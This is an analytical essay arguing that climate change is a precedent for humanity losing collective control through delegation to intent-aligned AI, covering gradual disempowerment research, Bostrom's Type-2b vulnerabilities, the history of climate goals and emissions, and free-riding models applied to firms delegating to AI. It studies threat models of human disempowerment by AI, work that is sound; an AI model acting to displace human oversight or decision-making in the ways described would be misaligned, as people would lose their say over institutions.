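# Climate change as a precedent for losing collective control through AI delegation

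## What the comparison claims

The operator of a coal-fired power plant controls how much power it produces and can shut it down. The plant also releases carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere and traps heat. The carbon dioxide from thousands of such plants, along with that from cars, factories and cleared forests, warms the planet, though no operator chose that warming. Governments accepted decades ago that it was dangerous and set goals for limiting it, but missed some of them.

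Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat the history of climate change as a precedent. Engineers may build AI systems that do what their owners want, and each owner may have good reasons to delegate decisions and work to them. If AI follows the same pattern as climate change, people could still collectively lose control over where society goes. Much AI safety research aims to make a system follow its operator. If the precedent holds, achieving that would not prevent this collective loss of control.

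### Control of a machine and control of an outcome

The argument depends on the distinction between individual and collective control. *Individual control* is an actor's ability to make its own equipment, organisation or AI system do what it intends. *Collective control* is the ability of a group, here usually humanity or its governments, to set a goal for a shared outcome and reliably reach it. Even if every plant operator has individual control of their own plant, that does not give humanity collective control of the climate.

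In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) offer a definition of control that covers both. They complain that writers on AI "loss of control" seldom establish what control is before discussing its loss. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. An honest lottery player may win but cannot do so reliably, and so does not control the result. Humanity does not control the sunrise either, because the definition excludes foregone conclusions and the sun will come up whatever anyone does.

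According to Chin and colleagues, a controller also needs four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs the plan ("requisite variety", a term from cybernetics); and parts whose own goals agree well enough with the goals of the whole. A power station has all four. On climate, humanity meets these requirements only partly. It senses the problem well, and it can set goals. Chin and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, as an agreement that a large part of humanity reached together. Humanity seems to have more trouble intervening and getting its parts to work toward the same goals.

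Chin and colleagues apply the scheme at three scales. The smallest is a single person, who runs the whole control loop in their own head. The next is coordinated groups, from a small firm to the international system. The largest is humanity. Unlike the other two, it has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Humanity can lose control gradually, through many local delegations that are often rational, even if no AI gains the control that people lose. Control is still possible at this scale, and their example of a working loop is the ozone layer. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has gradually recovered.

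### Intent alignment and gradual disempowerment

An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what the person or organization it works for wants. This does not require good values, and a system that faithfully pursues a firm's market share is as intent-aligned as one that answers the firm's mail. If an intent-aligned system is also competent, its owner has individual control. *AI delegation* means giving AI systems decisions or work that people used to handle.

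*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a scenario in which delegation to AI could become very hard to reverse. AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks. Competitors who refuse to use them for decisions fall behind those who do. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, a firm needs more AI just to keep up, and eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking their collapse. Each step is a small decision that saves time or money. The real record so far is more mixed. According to Chin and colleagues, the payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It cut its headcount, found that service suffered, admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could correct itself partly because it suffered the damage itself,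 whereas the climate comparison is about delegation whose harms fall mostly on others.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the best-known account of where this could end. It describes *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, states and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any AI seizing power. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. As AI becomes more competitive than people in labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose their place to those who do not. Pressure in one domain spreads to others because companies that gain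 by replacing people will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement. The paper argues that the result could be permanent and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

Humans could lose control in this way even if no AI system misbehaves, because the whole can drift while each system follows its local goal. The lay summary of *Position* states that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient to stop the process. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, said the same in an August 2025 interview. Robert Wilbin, who presented the interview, describes alignment as AI systems faithfully following the goals of the people who operate them, and summarizes the paper's claim as a loss of human control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

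Climate change appears in neither the abstract nor the lay summary of *Position*. The argument there rests on competition and a claim about why institutions serve people, not on a precedent. The climate comparison is therefore outside support for the thesis. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still operate if the comparison failed, and a successful comparison would not show that the mechanism is real.

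The definition of control helps show how the two cases are alike. For some ten thousand years before industry, the global temperature stayed within a range that suited farming and cities without anyone steering it. Emissions ended that, and humanity had to work to keep the climate tolerable. Strictly speaking, then, humanity did not lose control of the climate but failed to acquire control it had never needed before. Chin and colleagues mention a general objection of this sort, that people cannot lose what they never had. But the objection weakens the comparison less than one might expect, because gradual disempowerment also involves a benefit that people never had to secure. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions roughly served people because economies needed workers, and nobody had to arrange that need. AI could remove it before anyone has built another way to keep institutions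 serving people.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) has a section on "collective disempowerment", which notes that the risk might be real yet too small for any single party to be concerned about. It also stresses that ceding decisions to AI is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. A more recent essay, *human empowerment in an ai society*, distinguishes two outcomes. In the first, power concentrates in a few hands, as under an authoritarian regime. Climate change is a precedent only for the second, in which every actor loses influence at once because the system settles into a state that no participant wanted.

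*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in the gradual disempowerment thesis and points out that gradual scenarios, explicitly or not, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The climate record doesn't support that assumption, because warming required only that people keep burning fuel in machines they already had, whereas gradual disempowerment requires AI to improve until it can outcompete people in almost every role. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a slow danger leaves time to understand it and that powerful AI could help people respond.

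### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in order, the argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. Emitters had individual control: their plants, cars and factories did what they intended.
2. Emitters and their governments had warning of the shared harm.
3. Governments set a collective goal for limiting the harm, and the world missed it.
4. AI delegation is like emission in the respects that explain the miss, and intent alignment gives those who delegate individual control of their systems.
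5. So intent alignment does not guarantee collective control, even where people see the danger coming.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Engineering faults and accidents happen, but nobody attributes global warming to power plants running against their operators' wishes.

Chin and colleagues require goals to be plausibly attainable, and one objection is that certain climate goals never were. Missing those goals would show poor goal-setting rather than weakness in reaching goals. This hardly affects the argument, because they also count a group stuck pursuing unattainable goals as having partly lost control. A more damaging objection is that governments never wanted the goals they announced, preferred cheap energy, and got it. If that fully explained the missed goals, the climate case would be one of collective choice rather than lost control. A definition can't settle this objection,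 which depends on whether the same governments would have accepted deeper emissions cuts had they been sure that others would make them too, and on whose preferences the governments were acting on.

Premises 1 to 3 show, without relying on any claim about AI, that people can miss a collective goal even when every machine is under its owner's control and the danger is public. Climate change is one such case, and a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that individual control and fair warning always bring collective control.

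An optimist about AI can make the narrower claim that individual control brings collective control when the machines are themselves intelligent. A coal plant cannot warn its owner about the atmosphere or help negotiate a treaty, and an AI system perhaps could. The climate case does not test this narrower claim, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. "Alike" has to mean alike in whatever caused the climate failure. If the cause was that each emitter kept the benefit of burning fuel and shared the damage with everyone else, the cases have to be alike in who gains and who is harmed when a firm replaces its staff with AI. If instead a small number of fossil fuel interests blocked action that most people would have supported, the cases have to be alike in who holds political power, and the number of people who delegate to AI matters much less.

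One precedent is also not enough to estimate how likely the outcome is for AI. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook method for estimating a frequency from very few observations, puts the chance of another failure at (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *f* is the number of failures in *n* cases. With the climate as the only case, the estimate is 2/3. Adding the ozone layer as a success lowers it to 1/2. An estimate that changes this much with one more example contains little information. Even these figures are less reliable than the rule implies, because it assumes comparable cases that nobody chose for their results, and people use the climate as an example because it went badly.

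### Bostrom's worse global warming

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, named this structure six years before *Position*, in a passage about fossil fuels in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited means of preventing crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and a large population of actors has widely varying motives, with self-interest prominent among them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true,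 but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities by how the damage comes about. Some technologies would let a few malicious people cause mass destruction, and others would give a powerful state a reason to strike first. In the case he labels Type-2b, a great many actors have incentives to take some slightly damaging action, and the combined effect is civilisational devastation. The incentives must appeal to many people, and his examples are money, status and convenience. Global warming, for instance, would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive cars did so.

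Bostrom's illustration is a hypothetical "worse global warming", and he does not present actual warming as devastating civilisation. He asks the reader to imagine that the climate had turned out several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faced a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of the expected 3 or so. Fossil fuels might also have been more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy harder to develop. Or the gases might have accumulated for a long time with little visible effect until temperatures shot up. Emitters would have had no less control over their own equipment in any of these cases. The physical constants that determine how much harm a given failure to coordinate causes are a matter of luck, so mild damage in one case is weak reassurance about the next.

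AI delegation only partly fits Type-2b. The firms, offices and households that might delegate are numerous and individually small, as Bostrom's definition requires, but they have few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies held 88 per cent of the market for business access to large language models in late 2025. That concentration would give a regulator a convenient place to intervene, and it has no close equivalent among the world's car drivers.

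The harm also differs in kind. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. If AI systems took over nearly every role in the economy, it might keep growing, and people could lose their say in it without anyone dying. That outcome would not meet his main definition, but it could fall under a stricter variant that he mentions and sets aside, which counts the permanent blighting of humanity's future potential as a catastrophe alongside extinction.

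## Warnings, goals and emissions from 1965 to 2026

People often shorten the historical premises of the argument from precedent to "governments heeded the warnings and lost control of the climate anyway". "Heeded" could mean that governments believed the warnings, that they wrote goals into laws and treaties, or that they cut emissions by as much as those goals required. Most governments believed the warnings by about 1990, and the first climate treaty followed in 1992. Some countries have since cut their emissions substantially, but the world as a whole has not.

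### Four warnings

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on pollution. In its study of carbon dioxide, a group led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle expected the air to hold about 25 per cent more of the gas by 2000, and thought this could bring marked changes in climate "not controllable through local or even national efforts". The actual rise was about 15 per cent, but the group saw the control problem decades before anyone negotiated over it. It suggested scattering reflective particles over the oceans as a possible remedy, but did not suggest burning less fuel.

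Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists yearly emissions back to 1750. Fossil fuels and cement released about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1965, after subtracting what cement reabsorbs, and yearly emissions have since more than tripled. Summing these figures shows that about four-fifths of all fossil carbon dioxide emitted by 2024 was released after the report to Johnson.

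The second warning came in 1979, after President Carter's science adviser asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the climate models. A group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, still gave 3 °C as its best estimate in 2021, with a narrower range. Charney's group also warned that the oceans would delay the warming, so a large change might be unavoidable by the time anyone could see it.

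Neither report contained a target. The first prominent one came from a conference in Toronto in June 1988, where more than 300 scientists and officials called for cutting global carbon dioxide emissions to about 20 per cent below the 1988 level by 2005. The participants had no power to commit their governments to it.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC that same year, and its first report appeared in 1990. The scientists were certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the surface. They calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 per cent. They also said that observations would probably not reveal the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or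 more. Governments that acted in the early 1990s would therefore have been acting on a prediction that measurements had not yet confirmed.

The best evidence that governments believed the warnings is that their delegates approve the IPCC's summaries. Leaders also acknowledged the warnings in public. George H. W. Bush, for example, promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Belief was never unanimous, and fossil fuel companies later spent heavily to weaken it, but by 1990 governments were no longer acting out of ignorance.

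### From Noordwijk to Paris

Ministers from more than sixty countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in November 1989. The Dutch hosts wanted industrialised countries to freeze their carbon dioxide emissions by 2000. The United States, supported by Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union, refused to accept a date, and the final declaration gives the year 2000 only as the view of "many industrialized nations". The ministers also proposed a provisional aim of adding a net 12 million hectares of forest a year from the start of the 21st century, but the world's forest area has kept shrinking.

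The first climate treaty was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in 1992 and almost every state later joined. Article 2 set the objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but did not specify that level. Under Article 4, industrialised countries aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The level and the deadline are in separate subparagraphs, so no single sentence contains both.

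Even if countries had fully met Article 4, they would have remained far from meeting Article 2. About half of the carbon dioxide that people emit each year stays in the air, so the concentration keeps rising even when emissions are steady. Based on yearly figures from Open Climate Data, if every country had held its fossil emissions at the 1990 level from 1991 onwards, which is much more than anyone promised, the world would have emitted about 260 billion tonnes less by 2024, or a quarter less than it did. The IPCC estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes adds roughly 0.45 °C, so the freeze would have avoided about 0.1 °C of warming by then. The Noordwijk ministers described a freeze as a first step, and it would have been a useful one, but governments had agreed on nothing beyond it.

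The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding targets, under which their combined emissions over 2008 to 2012 were to average at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Developing countries had no targets, and the United States signed but never ratified. European environment ministers had endorsed a limit of 2 °C of warming in 1996, and the parties to the Convention adopted it at Cancún in 2010. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments tightened the goal to "well below" 2 °C and promised to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C. Each state writes its own plan under the agreement and faces no penalty for failing to meet it.

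Some countries also passed domestic laws. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 gave the government a legal duty to cut emissions over four decades. So governments did write the warnings into law, but they made no one responsible for meeting their goals for the atmosphere. When a text made a state responsible for a goal, that goal covered only the state's own emissions and usually required smaller cuts than were needed.

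### The goals beside the record

The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, estimates the world's emissions every year. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), released on 10 November, projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The uncertainty runs from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), so fossil emissions could still rise. Emissions from land use are rising, largely because of peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia, and they push the projected total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

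The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose from 356.42 parts per million (ppm) in 1992 to 426.8 ppm in 2025, according to WMO figures reported in National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026). The 2025 level is 53 per cent above that of 1750, so nearly half of the rise since 1750 came after governments signed the Convention in 1992. The yearly increase has also grown, from 0.8 ppm in the 1960s to an average of 2.6 ppm over the past decade, according to the WMO's greenhouse gas bulletin, cited in CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm* (2026).

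| Measure | Around 1990 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil carbon dioxide emissions | 22.5 billion tonnes (1990) | 38.2 billion tonnes (2026, projected) |
| Land-use carbon dioxide emissions | 5.8 billion tonnes (1990) | 5.1 billion tonnes (2026, projected) |
| Total carbon dioxide emissions | about 28 billion tonnes (1990) | 43.3 billion tonnes (2026, projected) |
| Carbon dioxide concentration | 356.4 ppm (1992) | 426.8 ppm (2025) |
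| Warming above 1850–1900 | about 0.7 °C (average of 1986–2005) | 1.43 °C (2025); 1.47 °C (January–September 2026) |

Total emissions are about 50 per cent higher than in 1990, and fossil emissions are up by nearly 70 per cent. The comparison is slightly rough because the 1990 figures come from last year's edition. Past fossil emissions are about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher in the new edition, according to Carbon Brief, mostly because cement seems to reabsorb less carbon dioxide than researchers had thought. Article 2 also covers greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The combined warming effect of the long-lived greenhouse gases grew by 56 per cent between 1990 and 2025, according to the US government index in dpa-AFX's *Record CO2 Levels To Impact World For Centuries* (2026), and carbon dioxide accounts for about four-fifths of that growth.

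Temperature is harder to read because it varies from year to year. WMO's *Earth’s climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026) gives 1.43 °C for 2025, while news.at's *Erderwärmung 2026 erneut dicht an 1,5-Grad* (2026) gives 1.55 °C for 2024. The figure for the first nine months of 2026 was 1.47 °C, according to WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026), and a strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific) is likely to raise the final number. The European Union's Copernicus service considers it almost certain that 2026 will be the second calendar year above 1.5 °C, Reuters' *This year set to be one of four hottest on record* (2026) reports. But scientists usually read the Paris limits as averages over about twenty years, so one or two hot years do not breach them. The average for 2016 to 2025 was about 1.26 °C.

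| Goal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Toronto conference, 1988: global carbon dioxide emissions 20% below the 1988 level by 2005 | Fossil emissions rose by about 34%, from 21.7 to 29.2 billion tonnes |
| Noordwijk, 1989, and Framework Convention, 1992: industrialised countries stabilise emissions, returning to 1990 levels by 2000 | They got there as a group because the former communist economies shrank; most of the others emitted more than in 1990 |
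| Framework Convention, Article 2: a stable and safe concentration | Carbon dioxide has risen by 70 ppm since 1992 and is still rising |
| Kyoto, 1997: industrialised countries at least 5% below 1990 over 2008–2012 | Every country that took full part complied; global fossil emissions in 2012 were about 52% above 1990 |
| Cancún, 2010: warming below 2 °C | Still open |
| Paris, 2015: well below 2 °C, with efforts towards 1.5 °C | The average is likely to pass 1.5 °C soon; "well below 2 °C" is still open |

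*Last 11 years have been hottest on record* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that WMO secretary-general Celeste Saulo told governments in November 2025 that it would be "virtually impossible" to hold warming to 1.5 °C without temporarily overshooting it, but still entirely possible to bring temperatures back down to 1.5 °C by 2100. The Global Carbon Project estimates the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than four years of current emissions. Last year's edition gave a budget of 1,055 billion tonnes, about 25 years of emissions, for an even chance of staying under 2 °C. Whether the world has missed "the climate goal" therefore depends on which goal is meant. So far it has missed the goal of a stable greenhouse gas concentration, and it is about to miss 1.5 °C, at least for a time, but it has not yet missed 2 °C.

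### Countries that met their targets

The Kyoto row shows that the record is not simply one of failure. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, checked the final accounts and found that all 36 countries that fully participated had complied. Only nine of them emitted more than their allowance and had to buy credits. Together, the 36 beat their target by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

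But Shishlov and colleagues attribute some 2.2 billion tonnes of that margin to what negotiators called "hot air". Kyoto measured progress from 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed. By 1997 Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had lost so much heavy industry that their targets allowed them to emit far more than they did. The same collapse explains the joint return to 1990 levels in 2000, because emissions in the former communist economies fell by more than a third during the 1990s while those of the other industrialised countries rose by roughly 8 per cent. Parts of the West also benefited from luck. German reunification closed inefficient factories in the east, and Britain's newly privatised power companies switched from coal to gas because it was cheaper.

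Trade explains another part of the fall in rich countries' emissions. When a British household buys a washing machine made in China, the factory's emissions count as China's. *Growth in emission transfers via international trade from 1990 to 2008* (Peters et al., 2011) reassigned emissions to the countries that consume the goods. The net transfer from developing to developed countries grew from 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year over that period, an increase larger than the reductions required under Kyoto. A rich country's falling total therefore overstated how much its way of life had changed. This does not show that climate rules drove the factories out, since cheap labour and Asian growth would have moved many of them anyway. The net transfer stopped growing in the mid-2000s, so offshoring explains much less of the reductions since then.

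Researchers disagree about how much the Kyoto Protocol reduced its members' emissions. Maamoun (2019) estimates that emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without it, whereas Almer and Winkler (2017) find hardly any effect among the major emitters. The evidence that policy helped is better for later years. Le Quéré and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers of declining CO2 emissions in 18 developed economies*, studied countries whose emissions fell between 2005 and 2015. Renewable energy had displaced fossil fuels there and energy use had dropped, and countries with more climate policies tended to have larger falls in emissions. But weak economic growth explained part of the drop in energy use, and a correlation across 18 countries can't establish how much the policies caused. Policy's contribution therefore can't be given as a precise percentage. Economic collapse accounts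 for most of the surplus under Kyoto, and deliberate effort probably accounts for a real share of the later reductions in Europe and elsewhere.

### How far anyone controlled the total

No government could have reached the atmospheric goals alone. China, the largest emitter, produces 32 per cent of fossil emissions. If it stopped entirely, the rest of the world would still emit about 26 billion tonnes a year, more than the whole world did in 1990. China, the United States, India and the European Union could do much more together, because they produce nearly three-fifths of the total. The outcome was therefore beyond any single state's control, but much less obviously beyond the control of the few largest emitters acting together.

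Nobody appears to have been steering emissions from year to year. Global fossil emissions fell in 11 of the 59 years from 1966 to 2024, according to Open Climate Data, and by more than 1 per cent in only four: 1981, 1992, 2009 and 2020. Those years coincide with a recession after an oil shock, the Soviet collapse, the financial crisis and the pandemic. The small fall expected in 2026 looks similar, since oil accounts for most of it and the Global Carbon Project links the drop in oil use to the conflict with Iran.

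However, policy can also work by slowing the growth of emissions, so requiring a fall is a harsh test. Total emissions rose by 1.7 per cent a year in the decade to 2015 and by only 0.3 per cent a year in the decade after. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add, and forecasters have lowered their projections of warming for 2100. People clearly have some influence on total emissions, but not enough to reach a goal reliably.

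The latest UN Emissions Gap Report, an annual comparison of what governments plan with what their goals require, shows how far governments' influence over emissions falls short of control. Returning to 1.5 °C by the end of the century would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). If countries carry out everything they have planned, emissions will fall by at most 8 per cent by 2030 and 15 per cent by 2035. A 45 per cent cut over ten years means a fall of nearly 6 per cent every year, slightly more than the fall in fossil emissions in the pandemic year of 2020.

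Those plans would miss the goal even if every government carried them out in full. The same was true in 1992, when returning emissions to 1990 levels could not have stabilised greenhouse gas concentrations, and under Kyoto, when the participants complied while the world's emissions grew by half. Much of the failure came from governments setting national commitments that did not add up to their shared goal, and less came from how they carried out those commitments. A treaty on AI could fail in the same way if governments agreed that people must keep meaningful control over their institutions, but each complied with national rules too weak to secure it.

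The record does not settle the objection that governments got roughly what they wanted. A government that refused a target date at Noordwijk, or submitted a plan it knew was too small, made a choice. But emissions figures cannot show whether it was waiting for other governments to act or doing what its own voters and fuel producers wanted.

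## How separate sensible choices add up to an outcome no one wants

A government can refuse to make deep emissions cuts and still wish that every government, including itself, had to make them. Both attitudes make sense, because a country pays the whole cost of its own cuts and receives only part of the benefit. The benefit to other countries is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who caused it.

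Nordhaus (2018) gives an example in *Climate change*, his Nobel lecture in economics. A country spends $100 on cutting emissions, which reduces damage around the world by $200, but only $20 of that benefit reaches the country itself. The world is $100 better off on balance, but the country is $80 worse off. It would do better by *free riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit while others pay for it.

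### Ten identical countries

A small model shows how large the shortfall can get. Each of *n* identical countries chooses an amount of abatement *q*, the emissions it cuts below what it would otherwise have released. Total abatement is *Q*. A country gains *b* from every unit of abatement, wherever it happens, so its benefit is *bQ*. Its own cuts cost it *cq*²/2. This formula makes each further unit cost more than the last, since a country makes its cheapest cuts first. Its payoff is therefore

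*bQ* − *cq*²/2.

The next unit of cuts brings a country *b* and costs it *cq*, the rate at which the total cost, *cq*²/2, grows. A country acting alone keeps cutting as long as *b* is larger than *cq*, so it stops at *q* = *b*/*c*.

If the countries instead choose together to maximize their combined payoff, the next unit still costs *cq*, but they now count the gain of *b* in all *n* countries. Each country stops at *q* = *nb*/*c*, which is *n* times what it would choose alone.

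With ten countries and *b* and *c* both equal to 1, each country acting separately cuts 1 unit. Total abatement is 10, and each country's payoff is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If they act together, each cuts 10 units, which brings total abatement to 100 and each payoff to 100 − 50 = 50. Every country would be more than five times better off, yet none has a reason to go first. A country that cut 10 units while the other nine stayed at 1 would end up with −31. If the other nine all cut 10 units, a country that cut only 1 would get 90.5, compared with 50 if it cut 10 as well.

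Kotchen (2016), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, derives the same two results for a model of emissions rather than abatement. He also points out the simplifying assumption that each extra tonne does the same damage however much the world has already emitted. Because of this assumption, a country acting alone in our example cuts 1 unit whatever the other nine do.

In the model, each of the ten governments makes the cuts it prefers given what the others do, yet all ten would vote for cuts ten times as deep if the vote bound everyone. So a record of small national efforts doesn't prove that governments never wanted the climate goals they announced, since they may still want larger joint efforts. Keeping them to such an agreement is a further problem.

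Because real countries differ, some may prefer the result of acting separately to the joint optimum. In Kotchen's two-country example, the joint optimum has the highest combined payoff but leaves one country worse off than separate action did. That country would vote against the deal unless the other compensated it. "An outcome no one wants" is exactly right only when the countries are alike, and how well it describes the actual climate depends on who suffers the damage.

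### How much of the damage stays at home

The *social cost of carbon* is the present value of all damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In the model, *nb* corresponds to the social cost for the whole world and *b* to a single country's share. A government that cares only about its own territory would charge emitters only that share.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses the same kind of model but lets the countries differ in size. Each country's share of the damage equals its share of world output. When countries choose separately, the average carbon price, weighted by country size, is the global cost multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. For ten equal countries that sum is 10 × 0.1², or 10 per cent, which matches the 10 units out of 100 above. For real countries it is about 12 per cent, and a more detailed model with twelve regions gave 11 per cent.

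These calculations assume that damage is proportional to output, but heat does more harm in some places than in others. In *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, Agarwala and Tol (2026) credit Ricke and colleagues (2018) with the first country-level estimates. Ricke and colleagues' central estimate for the whole world was $417 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with a 66 per cent confidence interval from $177 to $805. Their central estimates for five large contributors to that total were as follows.

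| Country | Damage at home per tonne emitted anywhere (2018 estimate) | Share of global damage |
|---|---|---|
| India | $86 (range $49–157) | 21% |
| United States | $48 ($1–118) | 11% |
| Saudi Arabia | $47 ($27–86) | 11% |
| China | $24 ($4–50) | about 6% |
| Brazil | $24 ($14–41) | about 6% |

If every country charged its own emitters for the damage done at home, the charges would cover roughly 5 per cent of the global damage, less than half of Nordhaus's 12 per cent. This is probably because the largest emitters' share of the damage is smaller than their share of emissions, while much of the harm falls on hot countries that emit less. In the central version, Russia, Canada and northern Europe gained on net from an extra tonne of emissions, though they lost in versions that allowed for longer-lasting effects on growth. If the central version were right, Russia would have little reason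 to want the joint optimum.

The economists Agarwala and Tol have since disputed these numbers, arguing that the 2018 study used a misspecified damage model that overstates the harm in hot countries and understates it in cold ones. Their own global figure is only $7 per tonne of carbon, or about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide, mainly because they assume that countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer. The two estimates of the global cost differ by a factor of about 200. In both, most of the damage from a country's emissions falls abroad. *$10 Trillion in Carbon Cost?*, a summary of a 2026 study in the journal *Nature*, reports a larger domestic share for the United States, using a different measure. It puts the damage from American emissions since 1990 at $10.2 trillion, with roughly 30 per cent of it inside the country. But that figure counts harm from past emissions, whereas a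 government deciding on a carbon price needs the cost of the next tonne.

US regulators have had to choose between *b* and *nb*. When Kotchen wrote, the government assessed new rules using the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, about $40. During President Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency counted only the damage inside the United States. According to Agarwala and Tol, that change and a higher discount rate together cut the official figure from $43 to between $3 and $5. In 2025 the government told its agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a statute required them to use it.

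How well the model fits governments' behaviour depends on which damage estimates are right. Nordhaus's lecture puts the efficient carbon price at $36 a tonne and the average actual price at no more than a tenth of that. Selfish governments would charge 12 per cent of the efficient price, or a little over $4, which is close to what the world was charging on his numbers. If the 2018 estimates are closer to the truth, the United States should have charged $48 a tonne for the sake of its own residents, but its actual price was close to zero. Free riding cannot explain a government's failure to protect its own people, so that shortfall would need another cause, such as the weight voters give to the distant future or the influence of fuel producers.

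Some governments have done more than the ten-country model predicted. The European Union charges its emitters much more than Agarwala and Tol's estimates of domestic damage would justify, and Agarwala and Tol report no discernible effect on its growth. Kotchen shows that this can be rational if a government expects other countries to respond to its cuts by making their own. The model is more reliable as an explanation of why the total falls short than as a guide to any particular country.

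### Ten firms that delegate

A similar model can describe AI delegation. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding, and is useful mainly for seeing what has to be true for firms to delegate more than they want to.

Each of ten identical firms hands an amount *d* of its work to AI systems that do what it intends. It gains *a* for each unit, in lower costs or better service. It also gains *r* for each unit by which it is ahead of its rivals' average, and loses *r* for each unit by which it is behind, as customers move to whichever firm is ahead. Integrating AI costs *d*²/2, because the easiest tasks come first. Finally, every unit that anybody delegates does a harm of *h* to each of the ten firms. If *D* is total delegation, a firm's payoff is

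*ad* + *r*(*d* − rivals' average) − *d*²/2 − *hD*.

The next unit of delegation brings the firm *a* + *r* and costs it *d* + *h*, so the firm stops at *d* = *a* + *r* − *h*. With *a* = 10, *r* = 3 and *h* = 0.5, the firm stops at 12.5. Without rivalry (*r* = 0), it would stop at 9.5.

If the ten firms choose together, *r* drops out, since no firm gets ahead when they all move at once. They also count the harm each unit does to all ten firms, which is 10 × 0.5 = 5, instead of each firm counting only its own 0.5. The joint optimum is therefore 10 − 5 = 5.

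| Situation | Delegation per firm | Payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody delegates | 0 | 0 |
| Firms choose together | 5 | 12.5 |
| Firms choose separately, without rivalry | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| Firms choose separately, with rivalry | 12.5 | −15.6 |

In the last row, every firm is worse off than if AI had never been available, even though each made the best choice open to it and every AI system worked as intended. A single firm that went back to 5 units would do even worse, at about −44.

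The excess over the joint optimum is 7.5 units. Of these, 4.5 come from the harm each firm does to the other nine, which is the same externality as in the climate model. The other 3 come from rivalry.

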